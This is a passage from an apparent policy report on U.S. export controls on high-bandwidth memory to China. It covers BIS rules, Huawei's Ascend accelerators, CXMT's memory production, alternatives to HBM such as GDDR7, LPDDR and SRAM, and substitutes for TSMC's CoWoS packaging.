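The exception's main weakness is that it covers little memory. For a stack of 110 square millimeters, the limit of 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter equals 363 GB/s, so the exception applies only between about 220 and 363 GB/s. HBM3E has more than three times the bandwidth allowed. Even the older HBM2E in Huawei's 910C accelerator is too fast, at about 400 GB/s per stack by Epoch AI's figures, or 3.6 GB/s per square millimeter. A Chinese maker of network equipment or scientific instruments that needs a current generation of HBM therefore can't use the exception, however harmless the product. The test on the finished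 chip is also only a proxy for AI. It would exclude a fast processor for weather forecasting, and China's supercomputers get no special treatment.

A worldwide limit could keep the accounting and drop the speed ceiling. A regulator might let approved makers of non-AI products buy modern stacks if the finished chips fell below an arithmetic threshold and the counts matched. BIS included the ceiling because it wanted to deny China the better memory altogether.

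No company appears to have said publicly that it has used the exception. A notice from BIS (2024) announced a code, C71, for exporters to enter in American customs filings when they claim it, but the code's existence doesn't show that anyone needs the exception. Those filings would also miss most of the likely trade, because stacks that go directly from South Korea to China never pass through American customs. BIS expected only about ten notifications a year under the exception. Demand may be small because designers of new chips rarely want slow HBM, or because the paperwork deters the few who do.

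BIS also issued a temporary general license to give companies time to adjust. It lets them ship HBM inside another product to any destination, as long as that product is not itself a controlled computing item. BIS explained that some HBM goes into consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI. Under the 2024 text, the license expires on December 31, 2026.

### New rules in 2026

Thirteen months after restricting the stacks, BIS made it easier to sell China finished accelerators that contain them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that meet two limits. Total DRAM bandwidth must be below 6,500 GB/s, and total processing performance must be below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations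 per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

- Nvidia H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, under the limit
- Nvidia B300: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, over the limit

The B300 also fails on bandwidth, at 8,000 GB/s. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify.

A limit on each chip's bandwidth does not limit total bandwidth, since four chips with 6,000 GB/s each have as much as three B300s. The rule's quantity limit therefore matters more. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment.

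The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so by that measure Nvidia's year-end stock of about 700,000 H200s was equal to about 700,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total production in 2026 will be 880,000 H100-equivalents. BIS still has to approve each license, and the rule does not guarantee any sales, but a few approvals could offset much of what China lost under the ban on HBM stacks.

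The latest change came on November 19, 2026, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the data-center control leaves out HBM stacks, which therefore remain under the 2024 controls.

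Under the November rule, a data center needs no license to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop. Because this exemption depends on purpose, it is much harder to police than the one for slow HBM. The same accelerators can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model within a day, and an inspector could not detect the change by counting parts.

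### Stockpiles and Huawei's output

Chinese firms began stockpiling HBM before the rule existed. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each in the last few months of 2024, or 208 million gigabytes, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The estimate is plausible but high. If most of the buying took place in the fourth quarter, it was part of the roughly $2.65 billion of HBM that went to buyers other than the four big American designers, which implies a price below $13 a gigabyte.

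Epoch AI works out how long the stockpile would last by assuming that Huawei got 80 percent of it and that 80 percent of packages survive assembly:

- Huawei's share: 0.8 × 208 million = 166 million gigabytes
- Used by the end of 2025: 300,000 Ascend 910Bs at 64 gigabytes and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs at 128 gigabytes, divided by 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes
- Left for 2026: about 45 million gigabytes, or 280,000 more 910Cs

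The remainder is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, it could make only about 150,000 more 910Cs. Either way, the stockpile covered most of 2025 and should run out in 2026, so the rule's full effect is delayed by about two years.

Huawei's production grew in the meantime. Epoch AI's model puts it at 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, with these sources of memory:

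| Ascend chips in 2026 | Memory | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus some diverted in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Diverted HBM | 80,000 |

The number of 950PRs comes from press reports of Huawei's plans, and the other three rows are model estimates. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, but that figure was also a plan. Epoch AI calls its estimate of diversion highly speculative. By that estimate, diverted HBM goes into about 5 percent of the chips Huawei makes in 2026, and it also made the stockpile last for about 150,000 more chips.

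Half of the chips have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, and kept its HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode. This is the clearest sign that the restriction is having an effect, since a company with plenty of HBM would have little reason to split its main product this way.

Measured against Nvidia, Huawei remains small:

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
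|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. The HBM rule explains at most part of this gap. Most of it comes from lower performance per chip, mainly because Huawei's processors are weaker. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot make transistors as small as TSMC's because other export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. If Huawei had enough memory to build 5.9 million chips of the same average performance, it would still produce only about 15 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

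H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, however, so they hide some of what HBM does. A 950PR counts the same as a 950DT because both have the same processor dies, although the first has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and the second has 4. Giving all 750,000 950PRs the faster memory would add 1.8 million TB/s, as much as 225,000 B300s have. That is a serious loss for Chinese AI companies, but it is less than 4 percent of the bandwidth in the chips Nvidia will make in the same year. (It also leaves out any chips that Huawei would have built and did not, for which there is no good estimate.)

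### CXMT and China's own HBM

How long the shortage lasts depends mainly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM. Epoch AI's forecast starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM:

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |
| 2030 | about 300,000 |

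The last figure is Epoch AI's own extrapolation, which assumes that CXMT triples its total capacity by 2030 and raises the share for HBM from 9 percent to more than 30. Epoch AI also assumes that a smaller company, XMC, produces a tenth as much as CXMT, and that it takes five months to go from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. It assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese designers take more.

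With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Measured by memory bandwidth, its share would be about 3 percent. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to 11 and the computing ratio rises to 9, so Huawei's weaker processors become almost as large an obstacle as its memory shortage.

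Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which all Chinese makers together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This is half to three-quarters of what Nvidia is making in 2026, and Nvidia would still be far ahead in 2030. Even in this case, denying HBM to China would have held back its largest accelerator maker for most of a decade. It would also have encouraged China to build an HBM industry that other governments do not control.

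News from late 2026 suggests that the early part of the forecast is too high. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the plans, who said that as few as 20 percent of the chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix, and the start of production within two months. At those rates, CXMT would get about as many working chips from 30,000 wafers as SK hynix would from 9,000 to 13,000.

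*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. The lack of volume production is hard to reconcile with 240,000 accelerators' worth of Chinese HBM in 2026. Without that HBM, Huawei's output would be lower by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 percent. The shortfall would affect the 2030 forecast less, which depends on whether CXMT can raise its yields and keep buying equipment.

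Equipment controls may constrain China more than the ban on HBM stacks. AI Frontiers puts CXMT three to four years behind the three leading makers and says it depends on foreign machines, including ASML lithography machines it has stockpiled. The ban gives CXMT a captive market, where even a product with a 20 percent yield can find buyers. The equipment controls make it harder for CXMT to supply that market, and without them the ban would probably lose its effect much sooner.

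### Differences from a worldwide limit

Huawei's experience supports the claim that AI chips cannot do well without HBM. Huawei is a capable company with government backing, yet it had to use slower memory for half its chips. But it was also short of advanced processors, so its experience gives little idea of how well Nvidia would cope with the same memory shortage.

The restriction only partly shows whether limiting HBM would harm general computing. Its density threshold did not cover ordinary memory, so Chinese makers of phones and PCs could keep buying it. But global HBM output never fell, so the rule provides no evidence about what would happen to memory prices or factories if production itself had to shrink.

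Stockpiling should be less of a problem under a worldwide limit. Chinese buyers could build up a stockpile because they were a small part of a large market. The world's buyers as a whole can store only the HBM they don't install. With HBM sold out, setting aside six months' supply would mean leaving six months' worth of accelerators unbuilt. A long warning period could still encourage memory makers to expand production before the limit took effect, which is a reason to keep the notice short.

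Diversion would also be smaller under a worldwide limit, since it depends on a large legal supply somewhere else. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei obtains ten times as much HBM through diversion in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. The memory would cost over $40 billion, more than the world market for HBM in 2025, and Huawei would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. With a worldwide limit, there would be no such surplus to divert unless a producer broke the agreement or stayed outside it.

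CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, is the producer most likely to stay outside a worldwide limit on HBM. Its HBM makes little difference to a policy of denial in 2026, because Nvidia's supply is so much larger. But if the other makers cut their output and CXMT did not, its share of the world's HBM would grow. A worldwide limit would therefore need China's participation well before 2030, but American export policy since 2024 has given China strong reasons never to depend on foreign memory again.

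## Huawei's Ascend 950PR and other accelerators built without HBM

The American export rule left Huawei short of HBM, so half the accelerators it planned for 2026 use another kind of memory. A worldwide limit on HBM would push Nvidia, Google and AMD toward the same substitutes, and how much AI computing the limit removed would depend on how well those substitutes work. The three options are GDDR, the memory in graphics cards; LPDDR, the memory in phones; and SRAM, which sits on the processor die. GDDR and LPDDR are much slower than HBM, while SRAM is faster but holds very little.

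### Two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies and different memory. Epoch AI gives these specifications, and Peddie, in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*, describes the same division of work:

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
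| Intended work | Prefill | Decode and training |
| Mass production | From early 2026 | Planned for late 2026 |

Huawei said in September 2025 that the 950PR would ship with in-house HBM called HiBL 1.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR. A purported photo of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. The timing also fits, because CXMT made very little HBM at the start of 2026 but plenty of LPDDR. The 950PR also has only half the bandwidth of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, though both have 128 GB of memory.

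The photo may not be genuine, and a slow kind of HBM would explain the bandwidth just as well. Huawei's production plans are stronger evidence that the 950PR doesn't use HBM. The 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026 need 96 million gigabytes of memory, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to get only about 23 million gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM that year, enough for 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs. If the 950PR used HBM, Chinese factories would have to be making several times as much as anyone has detected.

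Epoch AI also says that CXMT may have designed something in between for Huawei. Such memory could fall outside any rule that copies the American definition of HBM. If the 128 GB came as eight modules the size of HBM stacks, each would supply 200 GB/s, just below the roughly 220 GB/s at which the definition starts to apply.

The speed formula gives an idea of what the slower memory costs. TrendForce, citing the Chinese portal 163.com, uses the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up 35 GB in a 4-bit format. Each byte then holds two weights, so the chip does four operations per byte for every token:

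- 950PR, decoding 64 conversations: 1.6 × 4 × 64 = 410 trillion operations per second, 20 percent of peak
- 950DT, decoding 64 conversations: 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 trillion, 51 percent of peak
- 950PR, reading a 2,000-token prompt: 1.6 × 4 × 2,000 = 12,800 trillion, far above the peak of 2,000 trillion, so the chip runs at its peak
- 950DT, reading a 2,000-token prompt: also at its peak

Now suppose each chip handles a batch of 64 requests, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. Reading the prompts takes 64 × 2,000 × 140 billion operations. Writing the answers takes 500 passes through the 35 GB of weights.

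| 64 requests | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 9.0 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Decode | 10.9 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Total | 19.9 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

The 950PR has 60 percent less bandwidth than the 950DT but takes only about 50 percent longer to do the whole job. Huawei can also divide the work between the two chips. Two 950DTs would finish 128 of these requests in 13.3 seconds. One 950PR and one 950DT would ideally take the same time with half as much HBM, if the 950PR only processed prompts and the 950DT generated all the answers and processed the remaining prompts.

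These ideal figures assume that both chips reach their peak, that moving the KV cache from one to the other takes no time, and that decode reads only the weights. The result also depends heavily on answer length. Reasoning models may write 5,000 tokens instead of 500, and decode on the 950DT would then take 43.8 seconds, while prefill would still take 9.0. Prefill would be only 17 percent of the total time, and the mixed pair would fall well behind.

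Losing HBM would hurt an Nvidia chip's performance more than it has hurt Huawei's, because Huawei's processors are slow enough for slower memory to keep them supplied with data. In the 8-bit format, the 950PR performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, and its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second. Bandwidth therefore limits it on work that needs fewer than 1,000 ÷ 1.6 = 625 operations per byte, and arithmetic limits it above that. Nvidia's B300 has the same crossover. If Nvidia put the 950PR's memory on a B300, the crossover would rise to 3,125, and decoding 64 conversations would use about 4 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity instead of 20 percent.

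Wccftech reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR, partly because Huawei had made its software easier for Nvidia users to adopt. Chinese companies have few alternatives, so these orders are weak evidence that buyers with a free choice would want such a chip. Huawei sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, which has 112 GB of memory and performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, both below the chip's full specification. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei claims that the card is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 in that format. This comparison is of little use because the H20 has no native 4-bit arithmetic, and arithmetic was never its strength.

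### Graphics memory and Nvidia's Rubin CPX

Nvidia also planned a prefill chip without HBM, the Rubin CPX, although no export rule forced it to. It announced the chip in September 2025. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) explains that Nvidia left out HBM because HBM is the most expensive part of a leading accelerator and prefill leaves most of its bandwidth idle.

The CPX was to have 128 GB of GDDR7, the current generation of graphics memory, on 512 data lines at 32 gigabits per second each, for a total bandwidth of about 2 TB/s. The standard Rubin was then planned to have 20.5 TB/s. GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, and the CPX needed less than half as many gigabytes, so its memory would have cost about a fifth as much. Because it had a single processor die and no HBM, the CPX also did not need CoWoS packaging, so a chip like it would avoid both restrictions.

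The CPX would still have been powerful. Patel and his co-authors put it at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 60 percent of the standard Rubin. According to the speed formula, it could run at its peak on prompts longer than about 2,500 tokens. But when decoding 64 conversations at once, it would use under 3 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

Nvidia planned but did not build a flagship rack with 144 CPXs, which have no HBM, and 72 standard Rubins. The CPXs would have supplied 55 percent of the rack's arithmetic and 16 percent of its memory bandwidth.

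Nvidia never shipped that version. The CPX was missing from its roadmap in March 2026, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that some customers might still get it because they had already adapted their software. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia more or less dismissed the chip in a press Q&A without formally cancelling it. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, described it as delayed, perhaps until the Feynman generation in 2028.

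Later in the year the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who follows Nvidia's suppliers, reported that Nvidia had restarted the project with a different design. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, production of the new CPX was due to begin in the first quarter of 2027. It would have nearly the arithmetic speed of a standard Rubin, and 168 GB of HBM4 instead of GDDR7. On November 17, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), a short item on a small Hungarian site, reported that Nvidia had confirmed at a supercomputing conference that the CPX was cancelled. Both reports could be right, if Nvidia meant the original design or changed its mind again. If either is right, Nvidia no longer plans to make the GDDR7 version.

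Kuo's account suggests that Nvidia may have gone back to HBM for its capacity. A tray of eight new CPXs would hold 1.34 terabytes, enough for most long prompts and the KV caches they produce. Prefill needs little memory bandwidth, but it does need room to store those caches. If Kuo is right, Nvidia chose to use HBM in a prefill chip during a shortage, which suggests that the substitute was less attractive than it had looked in 2025. The new CPX would still need 42 percent less HBM than a standard Rubin.

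Nvidia already sells a GDDR7 chip with much the same specifications as the 950PR. The RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and can perform 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Epoch AI would not be surprised if American AI companies were using it for prefill. If a government limited HBM, some buyers could therefore switch to GDDR7 chips within months, because suitable ones already exist.

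### Phone memory and memory on the processor

In October 2025, Intel and Qualcomm both announced LPDDR accelerators designed for running models rather than training them. Intel's Crescent Island was to have 160 GB of LPDDR5X, the current generation of phone memory, and Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. Qualcomm's AI200 was to have 768 GB of LPDDR per card, and Qualcomm planned to start selling it in 2026. Neither announcement included a bandwidth figure or a measured result. Qualcomm said the AI200's successor, planned for 2027, would have more than ten times the effective bandwidth, so it evidently saw bandwidth as the AI200's main weakness.

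A card with 768 GB can hold a very large model, and LPDDR uses less power than most memory. Slow decode may be acceptable for work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarizing documents overnight, but a chat service needs faster answers.

SRAM, by contrast, offers high bandwidth but little capacity. Groq, a startup whose technology Nvidia licensed for $20 billion, builds chips that keep a model's weights entirely in SRAM. Nvidia's version, the Groq 3 LPU, has 512 MB of SRAM, with a bandwidth Nvidia rates at about 150 TB/s. That is nearly 19 times the bandwidth of a B300, with less than a five-hundredth of the memory. Storing the 35 GB model from the earlier example would take 69 of these chips, and a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would take 977, or nearly four racks.

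Nvidia replaced the CPX, a prefill chip, with the Groq chip on its roadmap. The Groq chip speeds up decode, the stage that most needs HBM, but it works alongside accelerators that have HBM. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes an arrangement in which Rubin and Groq chips split each decode step. The Rubin chips, which have room for the KV caches, do the attention calculations, which look back over earlier tokens, and the Groq chips do the feed-forward layers. Nvidia projects that adding Groq racks to Rubin racks will raise output per megawatt by up to 35 times for trillion-parameter models. This is the seller's best case, and it still includes Rubin's HBM. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese site that carried Kuo's findings, reported in late August 2026 that the Groq racks were in full production.

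Cerebras avoids HBM by making one chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, has 44 GB of SRAM with 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens per second for a single user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model on Cerebras machines, compared with 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell. Decode can evidently run very fast without HBM, but it takes a great deal of silicon. A trillion-weight model in 4-bit format would fill twelve of these wafers, while two Nvidia B300s could hold it.

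| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Suits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950PR | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | 1.6 TB/s | Prefill | In production |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1.6 TB/s | Prefill, smaller models | On sale |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX, 2025 design | 128 GB GDDR7 | 2 TB/s | Prefill | Dropped |
| Intel Crescent Island | 160 GB LPDDR5X | Not given at announcement | Running models | Samples planned for late 2026 |
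| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR | Not given at announcement | Running large models | Sales planned for 2026 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB SRAM | about 150 TB/s | Fast decode, with Rubin | In production |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | Fast decode | On sale |

### Matching one HBM accelerator

Nvidia cannot simply surround a Rubin with cheaper memory until it matches the 19.2 TB/s that HBM provides. A GDDR7 chip has 32 data lines, and a common type of LPDDR5X package has 64:

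- One GDDR7 chip: 32 lines × 32 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s
- One LPDDR5X package: 64 lines × 8.533 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 68 GB/s

| To match | GDDR7 chips | LPDDR5X packages |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950PR, 1.6 TB/s | 13 | 24 |
| Nvidia B300, 8 TB/s | 63 | 118 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 19.2 TB/s | 150 | 282 |

Space is one obstacle. A GDDR7 chip measures about 12 by 14 millimeters, so 63 of them would cover more than 10,000 square millimeters of circuit board, compared with about 880 for the B300's eight HBM stacks. Most of the chips would also be far from the processor, and signals at these speeds weaken quickly over distance and take more energy to send farther.

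The edge of the processor die is a tighter limit. Every data line needs its own circuits there, and Nvidia's largest graphics dies have 512 memory lines. Matching the B300's bandwidth would take 2,016 lines, about as many as four such dies provide. The B300 has two dies, which also need part of their edges to connect to each other and to the network. A B300 with GDDR7 could therefore reach perhaps 4 TB/s at most, half of what it has now. Manufacturers can mount a second set of memory chips on the back of the board, as Nvidia planned for the CPX, but that adds capacity without adding bandwidth, because each pair of chips shares the same lines.

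A designer can instead spread the work over more processors. Ten CPXs would together have slightly more bandwidth than one Rubin, but they would need ten processor dies, compared with Rubin's two main ones, and would draw about 8,800 watts, compared with Rubin's maximum of 2,300. They would also have to exchange data constantly over ordinary network links, because the CPX had no connection to NVLink, the fast network that joins Nvidia's accelerators.

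Replacing HBM in decode is therefore possible, but it takes several times as many advanced logic wafers. If accelerator designers did this on a large scale, a limit on HBM would start to act like a limit on those wafers, and much of the harm would fall on general computing.

### Putting less HBM on each chip

Designers who cannot get enough HBM can also use less of it per chip. Nvidia originally planned to give Rubin Ultra, due after Rubin, 1,024 GB of HBM in sixteen stacks of sixteen memory layers each. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had cut the stacks to twelve layers because Micron and SK hynix could not make the taller ones reliably. That alone would reduce the total to 768 GB. Epoch AI has since found reports that Nvidia was considering versions with as little as 192 GB because of the shortage, and its central estimate is 256 GB. Some of the reduction may reflect a smaller chip, since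 Epoch AI now expects Rubin Ultra to have between one and two times Rubin's arithmetic speed.

The HBM that Nvidia had planned for one Rubin Ultra would be enough for four chips with 256 GB each. Because designers can change how much HBM each chip uses, the effect of a limit on HBM is harder to predict. If supply fell by half and designers also halved the HBM on each chip, the number of accelerators would stay the same, though each would be worse at decode and could only hold smaller models.

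How much worse the chips get depends on what designers cut. Bandwidth depends on the number of memory stacks and the speed of their data lines, while capacity depends mostly on the number of layers in each stack, so a designer can remove layers without losing bandwidth. Huawei lists both the 96 GB and the 144 GB versions of the 950DT at 4 TB/s. It can therefore build three of the smaller version with the memory needed for two of the larger, and get 50 percent more total bandwidth.

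A regulator that limited memory by gigabytes would encourage makers to produce short stacks, which give more bandwidth per gigabyte. If it limited the number of stacks instead, makers would build taller ones, giving each accelerator more capacity. Counting both stacks and layers would leave less room for either response.

However, a third less memory can evidently reduce output by much more than a third when a large model barely fits. InferenceX, a set of benchmarks run by SemiAnalysis, compared racks of two Nvidia chips with similar bandwidth, the GB200 with 192 GB of HBM and the GB300 with 288 GB. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the GB300 achieved up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200. InferenceX attributes this to the extra memory, which allows a more efficient way of spreading the model over the chips, though the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic probably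 helped too.

Rubin's bandwidth has also slipped, because of the quality of HBM as well as its supply. Wccftech reported that problems with the base dies of the HBM stacks were making it hard for Nvidia to reach the 22 TB/s it had advertised. Nvidia's current figure is 19.2 TB/s, 13 percent lower. Nvidia first planned only 13 TB/s for Rubin, so this is a small retreat from an ambitious target and doesn't indicate that Nvidia is learning to do without HBM.

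### How much inference could move off HBM

The amount of AI computing that a limit on HBM would remove depends mainly on how designers divide prefill and decode. If all accelerators had to have HBM, halving the supply would halve the number of accelerators, apart from any savings per chip. If cheaper chips took over prefill completely, the accelerators with HBM could spend all their time on decode. For running models, the output that survives is then:

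output kept = share of HBM kept ÷ decode's share of accelerator time (up to 100 percent)

In the 950DT example, decode took 33 percent of the time with 500-token answers and 83 percent with 5,000-token answers. The table adds a case between these two, in which prefill and decode take equal time:

| HBM supply kept | Decode takes 33% of time | Decode takes 50% | Decode takes 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
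| 75% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 25% | 76% | 50% | 30% |

The table assumes that designers can get as many prefill chips as they want and can move KV caches between chips for free, so it shows the most that prefill chips alone could save. It leaves out slower decode on cheap memory, which would save a little more. Kuo estimates that processing prompts and building KV caches accounts for over half of inference work, which would put the industry in the middle column or to its left. But it is unclear whether Kuo means chip time or arithmetic, and the estimate comes from an account of a chip whose selling point depends on prefill being a large share of the work. The growth of reasoning models increases decode's share, while agents that read whole code libraries before writing a few lines increase prefill's.

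Even with that uncertainty, a mild limit on HBM looks weak. If supply fell by a quarter, AI companies could probably keep nearly all of their inference going once enough prefill chips were available. A cut of three-quarters would be much harder to work around, because there would be too few chips suitable for decode in every case in the table.

Training is more vulnerable to these limits than the table shows. Pre-training relies more on arithmetic than on bandwidth, but the CPX lacked the fast links between chips that large training runs need, and Huawei reserves training for the 950DT. Reinforcement learning is mostly decode, where the cheap substitutes perform worst. Limits might therefore slow the development of new models even if they barely slowed chat services.

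Huawei's and Nvidia's choices also suggest that HBM is hard to give up. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 has no further chips with memory like the 950PR's, according to Epoch AI, and the company plans to raise bandwidth to 14.4 TB/s by the end of 2028. It seems to regard the 950PR as a stopgap until Chinese HBM arrives. Nvidia dropped its GDDR7 design, the CPX, without selling any. But both companies expected to get more HBM later. If a lasting worldwide limit ruled that out, Nvidia would have good reason to revive the CPX, which shows that it can build an accelerator with 60 percent of Rubin's arithmetic performance and no HBM.

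### The effect on phones and gaming cards

Any accelerator that uses LPDDR instead of HBM takes memory that could have gone into phones. At 8 GB per phone, the 950PRs Huawei plans for 2026 use as much memory as 12 million phones, if their memory is indeed LPDDR. One AI200 card uses as much memory as 96 phones. These quantities are modest in a market of more than a billion phones a year, but Nvidia makes many more accelerators. If the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 each had 288 GB of LPDDR instead of HBM, they would use the same amount of memory as 212 million phones.

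Nvidia is already a very large buyer of LPDDR, which it puts beside the ordinary processors that run its accelerators. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rubin GPUs Have Reportedly Entered Production*, cites a forecast that Rubin systems will need more LPDDR in 2027 than Apple and Samsung combined. Memory shortages have already made phones more expensive, and if Nvidia also used LPDDR in place of HBM, phone makers would have to compete with it for even more of this memory.

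If AI accelerators used GDDR7, people who buy graphics cards would pay more. One CPX would have needed as much GDDR7 as sixteen 8 GB gaming cards. Evanson, a hardware writer at PC Gamer, welcomed the chip's disappearance from Nvidia's roadmap because Nvidia's gaming cards might now escape a steep price rise caused by scarce graphics memory.

Memory makers could offset some of this by using wafers they no longer needed for HBM to make LPDDR and GDDR. To be sure of sparing phones and gaming cards, a government would probably also have to limit how much of that memory accelerator makers could buy. That would be much harder than limiting HBM, because the same memory packages go into billions of ordinary devices, and workstation cards that can do prefill also have ordinary uses.

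## AMD's bridge packaging and other ways around CoWoS

CoWoS is easier to replace than HBM. CoWoS is TSMC's own packaging technology, but AMD, Intel and several assembly companies have other ways of joining dies with very fine wiring. A limit on CoWoS alone would therefore mainly limit TSMC. Accelerator designers could keep buying processor wafers from TSMC and pay another company to package them.

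### Interposers and bridges

TSMC's *CoWoS* describes the three kinds of CoWoS the company offers. In CoWoS-S, the original, all the dies sit on one sheet of silicon with fine wiring throughout. The sheet can be no larger than about 2,700 square millimeters, a little over three times the size of the largest possible die. Bigger sheets are hard to make because a single defect can ruin one.

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of copper and polymer. Its wires are at least 4 microns apart, center to center, which is barely fine enough for HBM. An HBM stack is about 11 millimeters wide, so one layer has room for roughly 2,750 wires beneath the stack's edge. If every second wire is a ground wire that shields its neighbors, about 1,375 remain for signals. That covers the 1,024 data lines of HBM3E but leaves little room for control signals. HBM4 has 2,048 data lines, so it would need at least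 two layers.

CoWoS-L uses silicon only where dies meet. Small silicon bridges with wires less than a micron wide connect one processor die to another or to an HBM stack, and coarser wiring makes the other connections. Nvidia's B300 uses CoWoS-L. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast in mid-2025 that CoWoS-L would make up 75 percent of TSMC's CoWoS by the end of 2026.

Most CoWoS is therefore already bridge packaging, which Intel had before TSMC. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Version of EMIB is ‘LSI’* (2020) introduced TSMC's bridges by comparing them with Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB).

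| Method | Where the fine wiring is | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC CoWoS-S | A full sheet of silicon | Since 2012 |
| TSMC CoWoS-R | Layers of copper and polymer | Since 2023 |
| TSMC CoWoS-L | Silicon bridges inside an interposer | Since 2024 |
| AMD elevated fanout bridge (EFB) | Silicon bridges on top of an ordinary substrate | First product in 2021 |
| Intel EMIB-T | Silicon bridges inside the substrate | Planned for 2027 |

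A rule covering only silicon interposers would miss most of what TSMC sells as CoWoS. Naming CoWoS instead would leave out other companies' packaging. It might also leave out TSMC's next product, since TSMC is reportedly developing an approach similar to EMIB, according to TrendForce's *advanced packaging market trends*.

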